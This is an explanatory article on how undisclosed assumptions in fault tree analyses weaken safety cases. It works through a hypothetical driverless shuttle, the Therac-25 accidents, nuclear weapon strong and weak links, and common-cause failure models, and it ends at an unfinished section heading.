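# Undisclosed Assumptions in Fault Tree Analyses and Their Disclosure in Safety Cases

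## Fault trees, safety cases and what counts as an undisclosed assumption

Fault tree analysis is a safety engineering method for finding out how a system can fail and estimating how likely the failure is. The analyst picks one unwanted event, such as an explosion or a missed stop, and works backwards to the failures of parts, software and people that could cause it. This produces a diagram, called the fault tree, and usually a probability for the event. The system's developer may then cite that probability in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Regulators and operators who did not help draw the tree rely on the safety case when they decide whether the system may run.

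The probability depends on assumptions that the diagram does not show. These may include a failure rate that somebody estimated without data, or a belief that two parts will not fail for the same reason. No analyst can avoid such assumptions. An assumption is undisclosed when the conclusion depends on it and the reader of the safety case does not learn of it or cannot find it.

### Where fault trees came from

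Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in the early 1960s to study the launch control system of the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. Three trees were enough to give an overview of the whole missile system, according to NASA's manual, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002). One traced the causes of an inadvertent launch, and another those of an accidental motor ignition. Boeing began using the method in civil aircraft design around 1966, and it spread further after 1970, when the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted failure probability criteria for aircraft systems.

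NASA was late to adopt fault tree analysis. An estimate early in the Apollo programme put the chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and getting them back so low that the agency gave up quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted fault trees sooner, after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) grew out of a course that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had taught since 1975. It was written for reactor analysts, and other industries then took it up. Chemical, petrochemical and pharmaceutical companies now use fault trees too.

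### Gates, basic events and cut sets

The unwanted event at the top of a fault tree is called the top event. The basic events at the bottom are failures that the analyst gives a probability and the tree does not break down further. Gates connect the two. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it happens. For example, a valve is shut when it should be open because its hardware failed or because somebody closed it by mistake. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen. In an example from Stamatelatos and colleagues, an electrical bus loses power only if both fuel cells and the battery fail.

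Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, gives the arithmetic for two events A and B:

Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B given A)

Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A and B)

If A and B are independent, Pr(B given A) equals Pr(B), so the probability of the AND gate's output is Pr(A) × Pr(B). The standard calculation uses this shorter form.

To get from the gates to a single number, analysts usually reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. One widely used algorithm, MOCUS, starts with a table that holds only the top event and replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate go into the same row, since all of them must occur, while each input of an OR gate gets its own row. When only basic events remain, the algorithm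 deletes the redundant rows, and each remaining row is a minimal cut set.

The probability of each cut set is the product of the probabilities of its basic events, and the probability of the top event is roughly the sum over the cut sets:

P(top event) ≈ P(M₁) + P(M₂) + … + P(Mₙ)

where P(Mᵢ) = P(first basic event in Mᵢ) × … × P(last basic event in Mᵢ)

Engineers call this the rare event approximation. The sum double-counts cases where two cut sets occur together, so it errs on the high side, and Stamatelatos and colleagues regard it as accurate when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1. However, only the addition is conservative. If the product for one cut set is too small because its events are less independent than the analyst assumed, the sum can fall well below the true probability.

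A few cut sets tend to account for most of the total. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that often only 10 to 20 per cent of basic events contribute significantly. Jahanian analyses a protective system with three sensors, a logic solver, a relay and two valves. It has seven minimal cut sets, and one of them, the failure of both valves, contributes 0.0000429 of a total of 0.00004497, or about 95 per cent. An error in the relay figure would therefore hardly change the result, but an error in the valve figure would change it substantially, because that figure is squared in the calculation.

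### A driverless shuttle

A hypothetical driverless shuttle carries passengers on public roads. Two detectors check its path for people, one using camera images and the other using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Both detectors are learned components, meaning their behaviour comes from training on data and not from a written specification. Either can trigger the brake. The top event is that the shuttle fails to stop for a person. Probabilities are per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which somebody is in the way and the shuttle has to stop.

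The camera and lidar detectors each miss the person on 1 demand in 1,000, and the brake fails on 1 demand in a million. The top event has an OR gate beneath it with two inputs, "both detectors miss" and "the brake fails". An AND gate joins the two detector misses in the first branch. Substitution gives two minimal cut sets.

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability per demand |
|---|---|---|
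| Camera detector misses and lidar detector misses | 0.001 × 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Brake fails | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Top event (sum) | 0.000001 + 0.000001 | 0.000002 |

So the tree gives a probability of about 2 in a million. The exact formula for the OR gate would lower this by one part in two million, so the approximation is harmless here. The safety case puts the probability of failing to stop at less than 1 in 100,000, which on paper leaves a comfortable margin of a factor of five.

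The brake's half of the total is a single figure for a mechanical part. The detectors' half is the product of two figures for trained models, and it is a thousand times smaller than either figure only because the two are multiplied.

### How a safety case uses the number

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace safety cases to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where developers once showed safety by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave developers no reason to assess their own systems thoroughly. A safety case instead requires the developer to argue that the outcome is safe enough. The nuclear, aviation, defence and autonomous vehicle industries use safety cases. Critics of safety cases say that an adequate one is very hard to write or review, and that a poor one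 creates false assurance. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Scope includes assumptions, which are conditions under which the case holds, such as how people will use the system and how well its safeguards work. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Development*, use a simpler split between a high-level argument and the supporting evidence. In their example, the argument is that two redundant lanes are sufficient as long as they fail independently. The evidence consists of reliability calculations for the hardware and a separate analysis confirming that independence. Without the separate analysis, the argument would depend on an unsupported condition.

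Many authors draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), SCSC being the Safety-Critical Systems Club in Britain. A goal is a claim, and a strategy explains how smaller claims add up to a larger one. A solution is a reference to an item of evidence. Three further kinds of node qualify the argument:

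- A context node defines terms or limits the scope of a claim, for instance to a particular route.
- An assumption node holds an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" that must be true for the claim or strategy to hold.
- A justification node explains why the author thought a claim or a strategy acceptable.

Context and assumptions attached to a node also apply to everything that supports that node, so the author need not repeat them. A justification applies only to the node it is attached to.

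For the shuttle, the goal might read "The shuttle fails to stop for a person on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands". The solution beneath it would be a circle labelled "Fault tree for failure to stop", much like the working group's example, "Fault Tree for Hazard H1". Under the group's rules, a solution is only a noun phrase that refers to a document and makes no claim. The fault tree's assumptions are therefore in that document, one level below the argument, and a reader of the diagram will see them only if the author also draws them as assumption nodes, which the notation does not require. The working group says that using GSN makes an argument easier to challenge but does not make it true, and reviewers cannot challenge assumptions that the author has left out of the diagram.

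### Where an assumption can sit

Undisclosed assumptions can be in four places in the shuttle's tree. The most visible is a value. The figure of 0.001 for the camera detector might come from a million test images, the supplier's brochure or an engineer's guess, and it would look the same in each case. Some values carry an assumption inside a formula. For example, when analysts derive a probability from a failure rate per hour, they normally hold the rate constant. Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that this assumes the part does not wear out and that early testing has removed every defective unit.

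A gate can also carry an assumption. The AND gate over the detectors is right only if either detector alone can trigger the brake. If the software instead waits for both to agree before it brakes, perhaps to avoid false alarms, a miss by either one is enough to cause the accident, and the gate should be an OR gate. With the same basic events and the same two values, the OR gate gives a failure on about 1 demand in 500, which is 200 times the claimed limit. The AND gate also carries the assumption that the two detectors miss independently.

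The boundary of a fault tree also carries assumptions, because the tree covers only the faults that the analyst judged realistic. The shuttle's tree has no event for the software that passes a detection on to the brake, so it effectively gives that software a failure probability of zero. If the software lost one stop command in 100,000, the total would rise to 0.000012 and the claim would be false, even if the detectors and the brake performed as stated. Stamatelatos and colleagues ask analysts to document the boundary and recommend showing each interface on the tree with its assumed state. The boundary also includes the definition of the top event, which they report analysts get wrong surprisingly often. For example, "fails to stop" could easily leave out cases where the shuttle stops two metres too late.

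Finally, an assumption can concern the conditions of use. A miss rate of 0.001 is an average over some mix of situations, and it holds for the shuttle only if the mix on the road resembles the mix in the test. Engineers call the mix in actual use the operational profile. More night driving or more rain could change the true miss rate without any change to the tree. Readers also need to know the number of demands, because they cannot judge from the probability per demand alone whether the shuttle is safe enough. If a fleet met a million demands in a year, 2 in a million would mean about two failures to stop, and the claimed limit would allow up to ten.

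These places overlap. A miss rate measured only in daylight is both a doubtful value and an unstated condition of use. It matters more that somebody checks both places than which label the miss rate gets.

### Four ways of being undisclosed

Some assumptions go unnoticed by everyone. If the shuttle's analysts never thought about lost stop commands, no document mentions the possibility, and even an honest author could not have disclosed it. Any fault tree can contain such assumptions, because analysts can judge whether a fault is realistic only after thinking of it.

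Other assumptions are recorded, but only in the underlying analysis. Wilson and colleagues, drawing on their experience of the aerospace, automotive, nuclear and rail industries, report that safety calculations often come without their formulae or assumptions. One of their examples is a simplification that holds only because the numbers are small. When the data change, somebody has to work out again what the formula was and whether it still applies. They also found that safety cases often depend on key individuals, whose knowledge of the assumptions behind a design is never written down. That knowledge is less secure than a note in an appendix because it is lost when the engineer leaves. The paper is good evidence that these problems occur, but it gives no counts from which to judge how often. Wilson and colleagues do not think most safety cases are flawed. In their experience, the engineering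 is normally sound even where the argument is hard to follow.

A safety case can also include an assumption without its basis, such as "The camera detector misses 1 person in 1,000." Stating the figure is not enough to disclose the assumption, because the conclusion depends just as much on the grounds for the figure, and a reader who cannot find them cannot tell whether it was measured or guessed. GSN's assumption node is unsubstantiated by design, so an author can follow the notation and still give the reader nothing to check. This is one reason to keep an assumption register, which lists each assumption with its basis, effect and owner.

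Finally, somebody may know of the assumption and withhold it. A developer might have test results showing that the camera detector does worse in rain, and leave them out of the safety case. Wilson and colleagues describe developers, customers and regulators as wanting different and often conflicting things from a safety case, which gives a motive for withholding, but they report no concealment. The omissions they describe come from the volume of analysis and from writing the safety case after the system is built.

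A reader who has only the safety case cannot tell whether nobody noticed a missing assumption, an engineer recorded it in a spreadsheet, or a manager struck it out. Telling these cases apart requires access to the underlying analysis and to the people who did it. Even then, distinguishing an oversight from a decision may depend on what somebody remembers.

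## Failure probabilities that are assumed, and the weakest component

The fault tree represents the shuttle's brake with a single number, a failure probability of 1 in a million per demand. The analyst calculated it from the supplier's failure rate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one failure in 12 million hours. To turn the rate into a probability, the analyst has to assume how long a failed brake can go unnoticed. That depends on how often the brake is tested and which faults the test can find, but the finished tree doesn't include this information.

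### From a failure rate to a probability

Fault tree software commonly offers three ways to set the probability of a basic event, and Jahanian uses all three for the protective system with two valves. The analyst can enter a fixed probability. For a part whose faults are detected immediately, the probability is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the average repair time, because the part is out of action only during repairs. For a part whose faults stay hidden until it is tested, the probability depends far more on the interval between tests than on the repair time.

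| Part | Failures per hour | How a fault comes to light | Probability that the part is out of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | At once, followed by an 8-hour repair | 0.00000048 |
| Sensor | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | Test every four years | 0.00088 |
| Valve | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Test every year | 0.0066 |
| Logic solver | None given | Fixed probability, no tests or repairs | 0.00056 |

The relay fails slightly more often than a sensor, yet it is about 1,800 times less likely to be out of action when the system needs it, because Jahanian assumes that the relay has no hidden faults. If its faults stayed hidden until the same four-yearly test as the sensor's, the same relay's probability of being out of action would be about 0.001, some 2,200 times higher. A reader who sees only 0.00000048 could easily conclude that the relay is unusually good.

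Exposure time, the period during which a failure would matter, needs the same care. For a part that has to keep working throughout a journey, the probability of failure is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the length of the journey, and both must use the same kind of hours. Suppose a shuttle drives eight hours a day. If the supplier counted driving hours and the analyst multiplies by calendar hours, the result is three times too high, and the opposite mistake makes it three times too low.

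### Hidden faults and the test interval

Ordinary stops would reveal most brake faults within minutes. The rate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour covers the remaining faults, which appear only during a full emergency stop, so the analyst must treat the brake like the sensors and valves.

Let λ be the failure rate and τ the number of hours between tests. Immediately after a test, the brake works. After t hours the probability that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. The probability therefore climbs in an almost straight line from zero to λτ, and the next test brings it back to zero. The average over the interval is half the maximum:

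q = λτ/2

Here q is the probability that the brake is out of action when somebody steps into the road at a random moment. Jahanian gives the exact average as 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ), if repairs are short compared with the interval. For the valve in the table, the exact formula gives 0.00654 and the short formula gives 0.00657, so the short formula is good enough.

With a daily test, τ is 24 hours and q is 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ × 12, or about 10⁻⁶, the figure in the shuttle's tree. With a test every 30 days, τ is 720 hours and q is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, three times the claimed limit for the whole shuttle.

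| Interval between brake tests | Brake fails | Shuttle fails to stop (brake plus detectors) | Below 1 in 100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | Yes |
| 7 days | 0.000007 | 0.000008 | Yes |
| 10 days | 0.00001 | 0.000011 | No |
| 30 days | 0.00003 | 0.000031 | No |

The claim stops being true when the interval between tests reaches about nine days, which is the break-even value for this assumption. A safety case that gives the brake's failure probability without mentioning the daily test omits an assumption that could easily change, since the operator may well set the maintenance schedule. An operator who switched from daily to monthly tests would make the claim false without changing the shuttle or the fault tree.

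The formula also gives only an average. Towards the end of a 30-day interval, the probability that the brake has failed is about 0.00006, twice the average. If Jahanian's two redundant valves were tested every two years instead of every year, each valve's failure probability would double and the probability that both have failed would nearly quadruple. The total for the system would rise from 0.000045 to about 0.00017.

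So far the calculation assumes that a test finds every fault. Engineers call the share that it does find the detection coverage. Suppose the shuttle's daily self-test finds 90 per cent of the hidden brake faults and the other 10 per cent wait for a yearly inspection in the workshop. The brake's figure is then

0.9 × λ × 24/2 + 0.1 × λ × 8,760/2 ≈ 0.000037

Nearly all of this comes from the tenth of faults that the self-test misses, and the claim is false even though the shuttle passes its self-test every morning. With these intervals, the self-test would have to find about 98 per cent of faults for the claim to be true. This coverage can be harder to establish than a failure rate, because measuring it requires another way to find the faults that the test misses.

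### People, handbooks and expert judgement

Some basic events are human errors. The shuttle's developer might add a remote supervisor who watches the cameras and can stop the vehicle, and assume that the supervisor reacts too late 1 time in 10. An AND gate joining this event to the two detector misses would reduce the branch's probability from 0.000001 to 0.0000001, provided the supervisor's errors were independent of the detectors' misses.

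Analysts have long estimated such figures with the Technique for Human Error-Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain developed at Sandia National Laboratories for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst splits a task into steps and looks up an error probability for each in a database that draws on plant records and expert judgement, then adjusts these values for the working conditions and reduces them where somebody could catch the mistake in time. Even so, analysts have reached very different figures for the same task. For the remote supervisor, the true value would depend on how many shuttles one person watches and how many seconds remain to act, and a reader cannot work out either from "1 in 10".

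When a part has no failure records, analysts use generic data (average failure rates for parts of the same kind) or ask experts. There may be no alternative for a new design. But using a generic rate for a valve assumes that it operates under much the same pressures, with much the same fluids and maintenance, as the valves in the database. An expert may know about conditions that no database covers, but is unlikely to have seen enough failures to distinguish a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million.

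### Why one component can decide the result

Since any one input is enough, the event above an OR gate cannot be less likely than its most likely input:

P(A or B) ≥ the larger of P(A) and P(B)

With monthly brake tests, the shuttle would fail to stop on at least 3 in 100,000 demands even if the detectors never missed anybody. The output of an AND gate, by contrast, can be no more likely than its least likely input.

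For the shuttle to meet its limit of 1 in 100,000, every input to the top OR gate must be below that limit. One wrong value can therefore make a false claim look true. Suppose a component fails on 1 demand in 10,000, but the analyst enters 10⁻¹¹. The component then adds almost nothing to the calculated total. Analysts often rank basic events by their contribution to decide which figures to recheck, and this component would be at the bottom of the list.

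A weakest-component assumption is an assumption about which component is most likely to fail or how likely it is to fail, or an assumption that a chosen component will fail first. An analyst makes one by leaving out a component whose failure probability nobody can measure, or by assigning it a very low probability. Designers also make one when they rely on a particular part to fail before another. The Therac-25 is a well-documented case in which analysts could not measure a component's failure probability, and American nuclear weapons contain parts that have to fail before others.

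### The computer in the Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

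The machine could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needs a beam current some 100 times higher, and a filter on a rotating turntable has to be in the beam's path to reduce the dose to a safe level. If the turntable is in the wrong position, the patient receives far too much radiation. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for protection and chose not to duplicate all of the earlier machine's safety hardware.

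AECL analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree, which depended on three stated assumptions:

- Extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and the analysis did not include any that remained.
- Software does not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying.
- Errors in running the program come from faulty hardware or from random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise.

The tree did include the computer. AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy", an event under an OR gate leading to the wrong beam energy, and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode". AECL justified neither number in its report. Leveson and Turner conclude from the stated assumptions that the tree apparently covered only hardware failures of the computer.

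AECL's fault tree included the computer with a very small failure probability, so anyone checking whether AECL had considered the computer might reasonably have taken the matter as settled. The assumption that software does not wear out is true, but software can still contain errors from the start.

AECL had also tested the software less than its first assumption suggests. Its quality assurance manager testified that the company had done a "small amount" of software testing on a simulator and had mostly tested the system as a whole. He told a meeting of users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if no dangerous error had occurred in that time, one could conclude with 50 per cent confidence only that such errors happen less than about once in 3,900 hours.

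AECL also could not rely on the good record of the older Therac-20. That machine contained the same software error that investigators linked to the deaths of patients in Tyler, Texas, but Leveson and Turner report that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. Its record reflected the software and interlocks together, so it provided little evidence of how safe the software would be without the interlocks.

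AECL made a similar mistake after the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but the company suspected one of the microswitches that report the turntable's position. It changed the design and told hospitals that the new version was better "by at least five orders of magnitude". Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have got this figure by combining the failure probabilities of the microswitch and other interlocks through an AND gate, which would again have left out the software. Four of the six accidents happened after the change.

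A fault tree that assumed the operators would notice trouble would have been just as misleading. Malfunction messages were so common that one operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to them, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. At Hamilton the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, which was standard practice, and did so again each time the machine paused. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

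After the accidents, AECL produced a new analysis, described in *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to the same article. The company gave every software event a generic failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, which it justified by the software's past performance. For a one-minute treatment, that is a probability of about 1.7 in a million. If the earlier 10⁻¹¹ was also per treatment, the new value was more than 100,000 times higher. AECL acknowledged in its report that the results of many of its fault trees depended on the rate chosen for software. According to the sidebar, using a single rate for every kind of software error makes no more sense than using one for everything that can go wrong with a car.

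The new analysis was better in other respects. AECL did not assume that the software would limit the effects of a fault it had caused, and it hired an outside consultant to inspect the code. The inspection found no improper paths in the functions for beam scanning and energy selection, but the code was too complex to give much confidence in their reliability. AECL therefore added interlocks for those two functions that worked independently of the computer. The safety of these functions then depended much less on whether the failure probability assigned to the software was correct.

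Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on any single cause, and their account does not show that the 1983 fault tree led AECL to leave out the hardware protection. They criticise such analyses for excluding whatever is difficult to quantify, which may affect safety more than everything that is included. AECL's analysis did state that it excluded residual software errors. But that exclusion leaves little meaning in the probability of 10⁻¹¹ given for "Computer selects wrong energy", and readers would realise this only if they connected the exclusion to the figure.

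### Parts that have to fail first

*A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) reports that the safety of early American nuclear weapons depended on assumptions, without a technical basis, about how parts would behave in an accident. Engineers assumed that soldered joints would open, or that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud, but some short circuits could set off further faults and increase the danger. Later tests showed that wiring and circuit boards behaved unpredictably in accident conditions. None of the 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons caused even a partial nuclear detonation, but 25 of the older safety switches operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981, according to Donnell's accompanying slides.

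In the newer design, a barrier around the parts critical to detonation keeps out stray electrical energy. Energy can pass through the barrier only via a strong link, a robust switch that stays open until it receives a specific signal. Inside the barrier is a weak link, a part the weapon needs to detonate, such as a capacitor. Designers choose a weak link that will fail irreversibly in conditions too mild to defeat the strong link. In a fire, the weapon should therefore become inoperable while the strong link is still blocking the energy. Donnell's slides illustrate this with a weak link that fails at 300°F (about 150°C) and a strong link that fails at 1,100°F (about 590°C).

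A gap of 800 degrees between failure temperatures may not be enough, because the two links can be at different temperatures at the same moment. Donnell's illustration is labelled "worst case directional fire", and a fire on one side of a weapon could heat the strong link much faster than the weak link. Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, describe the outcome as a race, because the links have different failure temperatures and heat up differently.

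An example with invented heating rates shows how the strong link could fail before the weak link. Both links start at 70°F. The fire heats the strong link by 100°F a minute and the weak link, which is on the sheltered side, by 20°F a minute. The strong link reaches 1,100°F after 10.3 minutes, but the weak link does not reach 300°F until 11.5 minutes. For the 1.2 minutes in between, the barrier has failed and the weapon is still operable. At steady rates from this starting temperature, the strong link fails first whenever it heats more than about 4.5 times as fast as the weak link.

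Helton and colleagues calculate the probability that the strong link fails first, which they call the probability of loss of assured safety. It is higher than the probability of a detonation, because a weapon whose strong link has failed will not necessarily operate. The calculation requires a temperature curve for each link and a distribution of failure temperatures, because manufactured parts vary. In a system with several strong links, the analyst must also decide whether safety is lost when one of them fails before any weak link, or only when all of them do. In *Evidence Theory Representations for Properties Associated With Weak Link/ Strong Link Systems*, Brooks, Darby and Helton examine the margins in both time and temperature for one weak link and two strong links.

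An ordinary AND gate cannot represent the race, because its output is the same whichever input fails first. After a long fire both links may have failed, which is safe if the weak link failed first and potentially dangerous if it did not. The analyst needs either a gate that accounts for order or a separate calculation like the one by Helton and colleagues. If the tree contains only a small probability for "strong link fails first", the reader needs to know which fires the analyst considered and how the heat spread.

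### From one in a thousand to one in a million

The strong links must also keep the probability of a premature nuclear detonation, before the weapon receives the signals that enable it, to no more than one in a million per credible accident. According to *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), a report to the Armed Services Committee of the US House of Representatives, analyses and tests gave confidence that a single strong link isolates the warhead to better than one part in a thousand over a very broad range of accident conditions. The design therefore has two strong links, because 0.001 × 0.001 is 0.000001. As with the shuttle's two detectors, this multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent.

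Even the figure of one in a thousand is hard to confirm by testing. If a part fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this falls to one half at about 700 tests. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, likewise states that about 700 tests without a failure would show with 50 per cent confidence that one safety subsystem meets its requirement, and only for one subset of conditions. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 such tests. Confirming the shuttle's brake figure of one in a million directly would take about 700,000 emergency stops without a failure, even at 50 per cent confidence.

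Sandia cannot simply run more tests. Donnell points out that realistic accident tests destroy the hardware and are prohibitively expensive, and that the facilities for some of them do not exist. He adds that no number of destructive tests would be enough, given the uncertainty about what an accident might involve. Drell and colleagues likewise consider it physically impossible to confirm figures such as one in a million for all contingencies. Yet they also say that the system of strong and weak links suits probabilistic risk assessment well. The two statements are compatible if the assessment is meant to find the largest risks and compare designs, which can be useful even when nobody can verify the final number.

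Sandia's engineers try to rely as little as possible on predicting the accident. They choose weak links whose failure follows from a basic physical property, such as a melting point, and use fault trees to identify the features that need the strictest control in design and manufacture. Brewer acknowledges that some judgement remains. His slides describe each subsystem as "asserted" to meet one in a thousand, based on engineering design, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement. A separate department at Sandia, with its own funding and management, can challenge those assertions at any stage of a weapon's life.

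## The assumption that components fail independently

The shuttle's two detectors, like the two strong links in a nuclear weapon, have a one-in-a-million chance of both failing only if they fail independently. The analyst's figure of 0.001 for the lidar detector is its miss rate for people in general, and it may do much worse with the people the camera detector misses. Given a brake failure probability of 1 in a million, the shuttle stays below its limit of 1 in 100,000 only if the lidar detector finds more than 99.1 per cent of those people. No amount of testing each detector separately can show whether it does.

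### Shared causes

The shuttle's tree looks the same whether the detectors have separate power supplies or share one. Suppose they share one, and on 2 demands in 100,000 a drop in voltage freezes both detectors on an old image. If the analyst enters the voltage drop as one basic event beneath both detectors, the reduction to minimal cut sets will show that this event alone is enough to cause the accident, and the probability of the top event rises to about 0.000022. If the analyst instead enters "camera loses voltage" and "lidar loses voltage" as two events, the software multiplies their probabilities, and the shared supply adds almost nothing to the result.

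*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) examined some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations for shared causes of failure. In one case, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. They all drew hydraulic power from a unit that had just been overhauled, and air had probably remained in the lines. Components can also fail together because they share an environment, as when a set of flame detectors is exposed to the same sea spray, or because they share maintenance, as when one technician makes the same mistake calibrating every level sensor on a tank. On the shuttle, heavy rain could affect both the camera and the lidar, and a mechanic refitting the roof panel could tilt them both.

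A component suffers a secondary failure when conditions outside its design limits make it fail, and another component's failure may create those conditions. For example, a faulty heater on the shuttle's camera might overheat the lidar next to it. Guidelines have long encouraged analysts to include secondary failures in the tree. But Dunnett and Andrews (2003) point out in *Analysis of fault trees with secondary failures* that the resulting tree can represent the logic accurately and still give wrong probabilities, because the usual calculation multiplies the events' probabilities as if the events were independent.

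### The beta factor

Analysts can rarely list every shared cause, so they often cover the rest with a single number. The beta factor, β, is the assumed share of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partner. According to *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology*, it is the basis of the best-known and most widely used model of common-cause failure. The model splits a failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ. The same split works for probabilities per demand. With a beta factor of 5 per cent, the shuttle's figures become:

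| Cause | Calculation | Probability per demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors miss for a shared reason | 0.05 × 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| Both detectors miss independently | (0.95 × 0.001)² | 0.0000009 |
| Brake fails | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Top event (sum) | | 0.000052 |

The total is 26 times the original figure and five times the claimed limit. Nearly all of it comes from the shared part, which is not squared, so better detectors help less than the original tree suggests. Halving both miss rates would halve the probability that both detectors miss, rather than reduce it by three quarters as in the original tree. The total would equal the claimed limit at a beta factor of about 0.8 per cent.

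Few analysts could say with confidence whether the true value is above or below that. Hauge and colleagues report that the values suggested for the petroleum industry came mostly from expert judgement and from nuclear plants. In 1987, Humphreys published one of the first methods for choosing a value for a particular system. It scores eight factors in the system's design, operation and environment. Experts set the weights, and the result can be anywhere from 0.01 to 30 per cent.

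IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity and staff training. The answers give a figure between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors, and between 0.5 and 5 per cent for logic solvers, the computers that process the sensors' signals. Even the best score for a sensor would put the shuttle at 0.000012, just over its limit. But the detectors are software, and a developer who classed them as logic solvers could get 0.5 per cent and a total of 0.000007, which is below the limit. Whether the claim is true would then depend on a classification that few safety cases would mention.

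Field data suggest that the usual values are too low. Hauge and colleagues propose beta factors between 11 and 20 per cent for seven groups of equipment, for which the industry's 2013 handbook gave 5 to 7 per cent. For fire detectors, they counted 65 dangerous failures that had gone unnoticed until a test or a real demand, and 19 of these belonged to common-cause events. They propose 15 per cent for these detectors, which would make the shuttle figure 0.00015. The samples are small, and the installations differed widely. Some had no common-cause failures in certain groups, while in others the share was excessive. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that ran the study, has since used more operating experience to revise its common-cause values in the *PDS data handbook* (2021).

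A new design has no operating experience to draw on. Using the 15 per cent figure for the shuttle would assume that rain, glare and software errors link a camera and a lidar about as strongly as salt water and bad calibration link a group of fire detectors. Under the checklist, the shuttle would also get credit for using two measuring principles, even if nobody had checked whether the two detectors miss different people. A beta factor of 5 per cent is still a guess for the shuttle, though it is more realistic than the zero implied by the original tree.

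### Situations that are hard for both detectors

Both detectors can also miss the same person when nothing has broken. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard, perhaps because somebody crosses an unlit road in heavy rain. Each detector misses a tenth of the people in these situations and nobody in any other. Its overall miss rate is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, exactly as in the tree. Suppose also that within the hard situations the two detectors miss people independently of each other. The probability that both miss is

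0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

The camera detector misses people only in hard situations, and in those situations the lidar detector misses 1 person in 10. This is 100 times the figure in the tree, and it puts the top event at about 0.0001, ten times the limit.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived the general result for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write to one specification, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them that fail on input x. If two teams work independently, the probability that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². In use, the inputs vary, so this has to be averaged over all of them. The variance of θ is by definition the average of θ² minus the square of the average, which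 gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The term (E[θ])² is the product that a fault tree would use. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs and can never be negative. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that never occur in practice. In the shuttle example, the product is 0.000001 and the variance is 0.000099, which add up to 0.0001.

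The teams in this model never communicate, and for any given input their programs fail independently. Failures are still dependent across inputs, because one program's failure is evidence that the input was difficult and that the other program is more likely to fail too. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five kinds of input, in which a program fails on average with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent across inputs, the probability that two separately written programs both fail would be 0.0058 squared, or about 0.00003. It is actually 0.0037, so the second program prevents only about a third of the first one's failures.

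### When the covariance is negative

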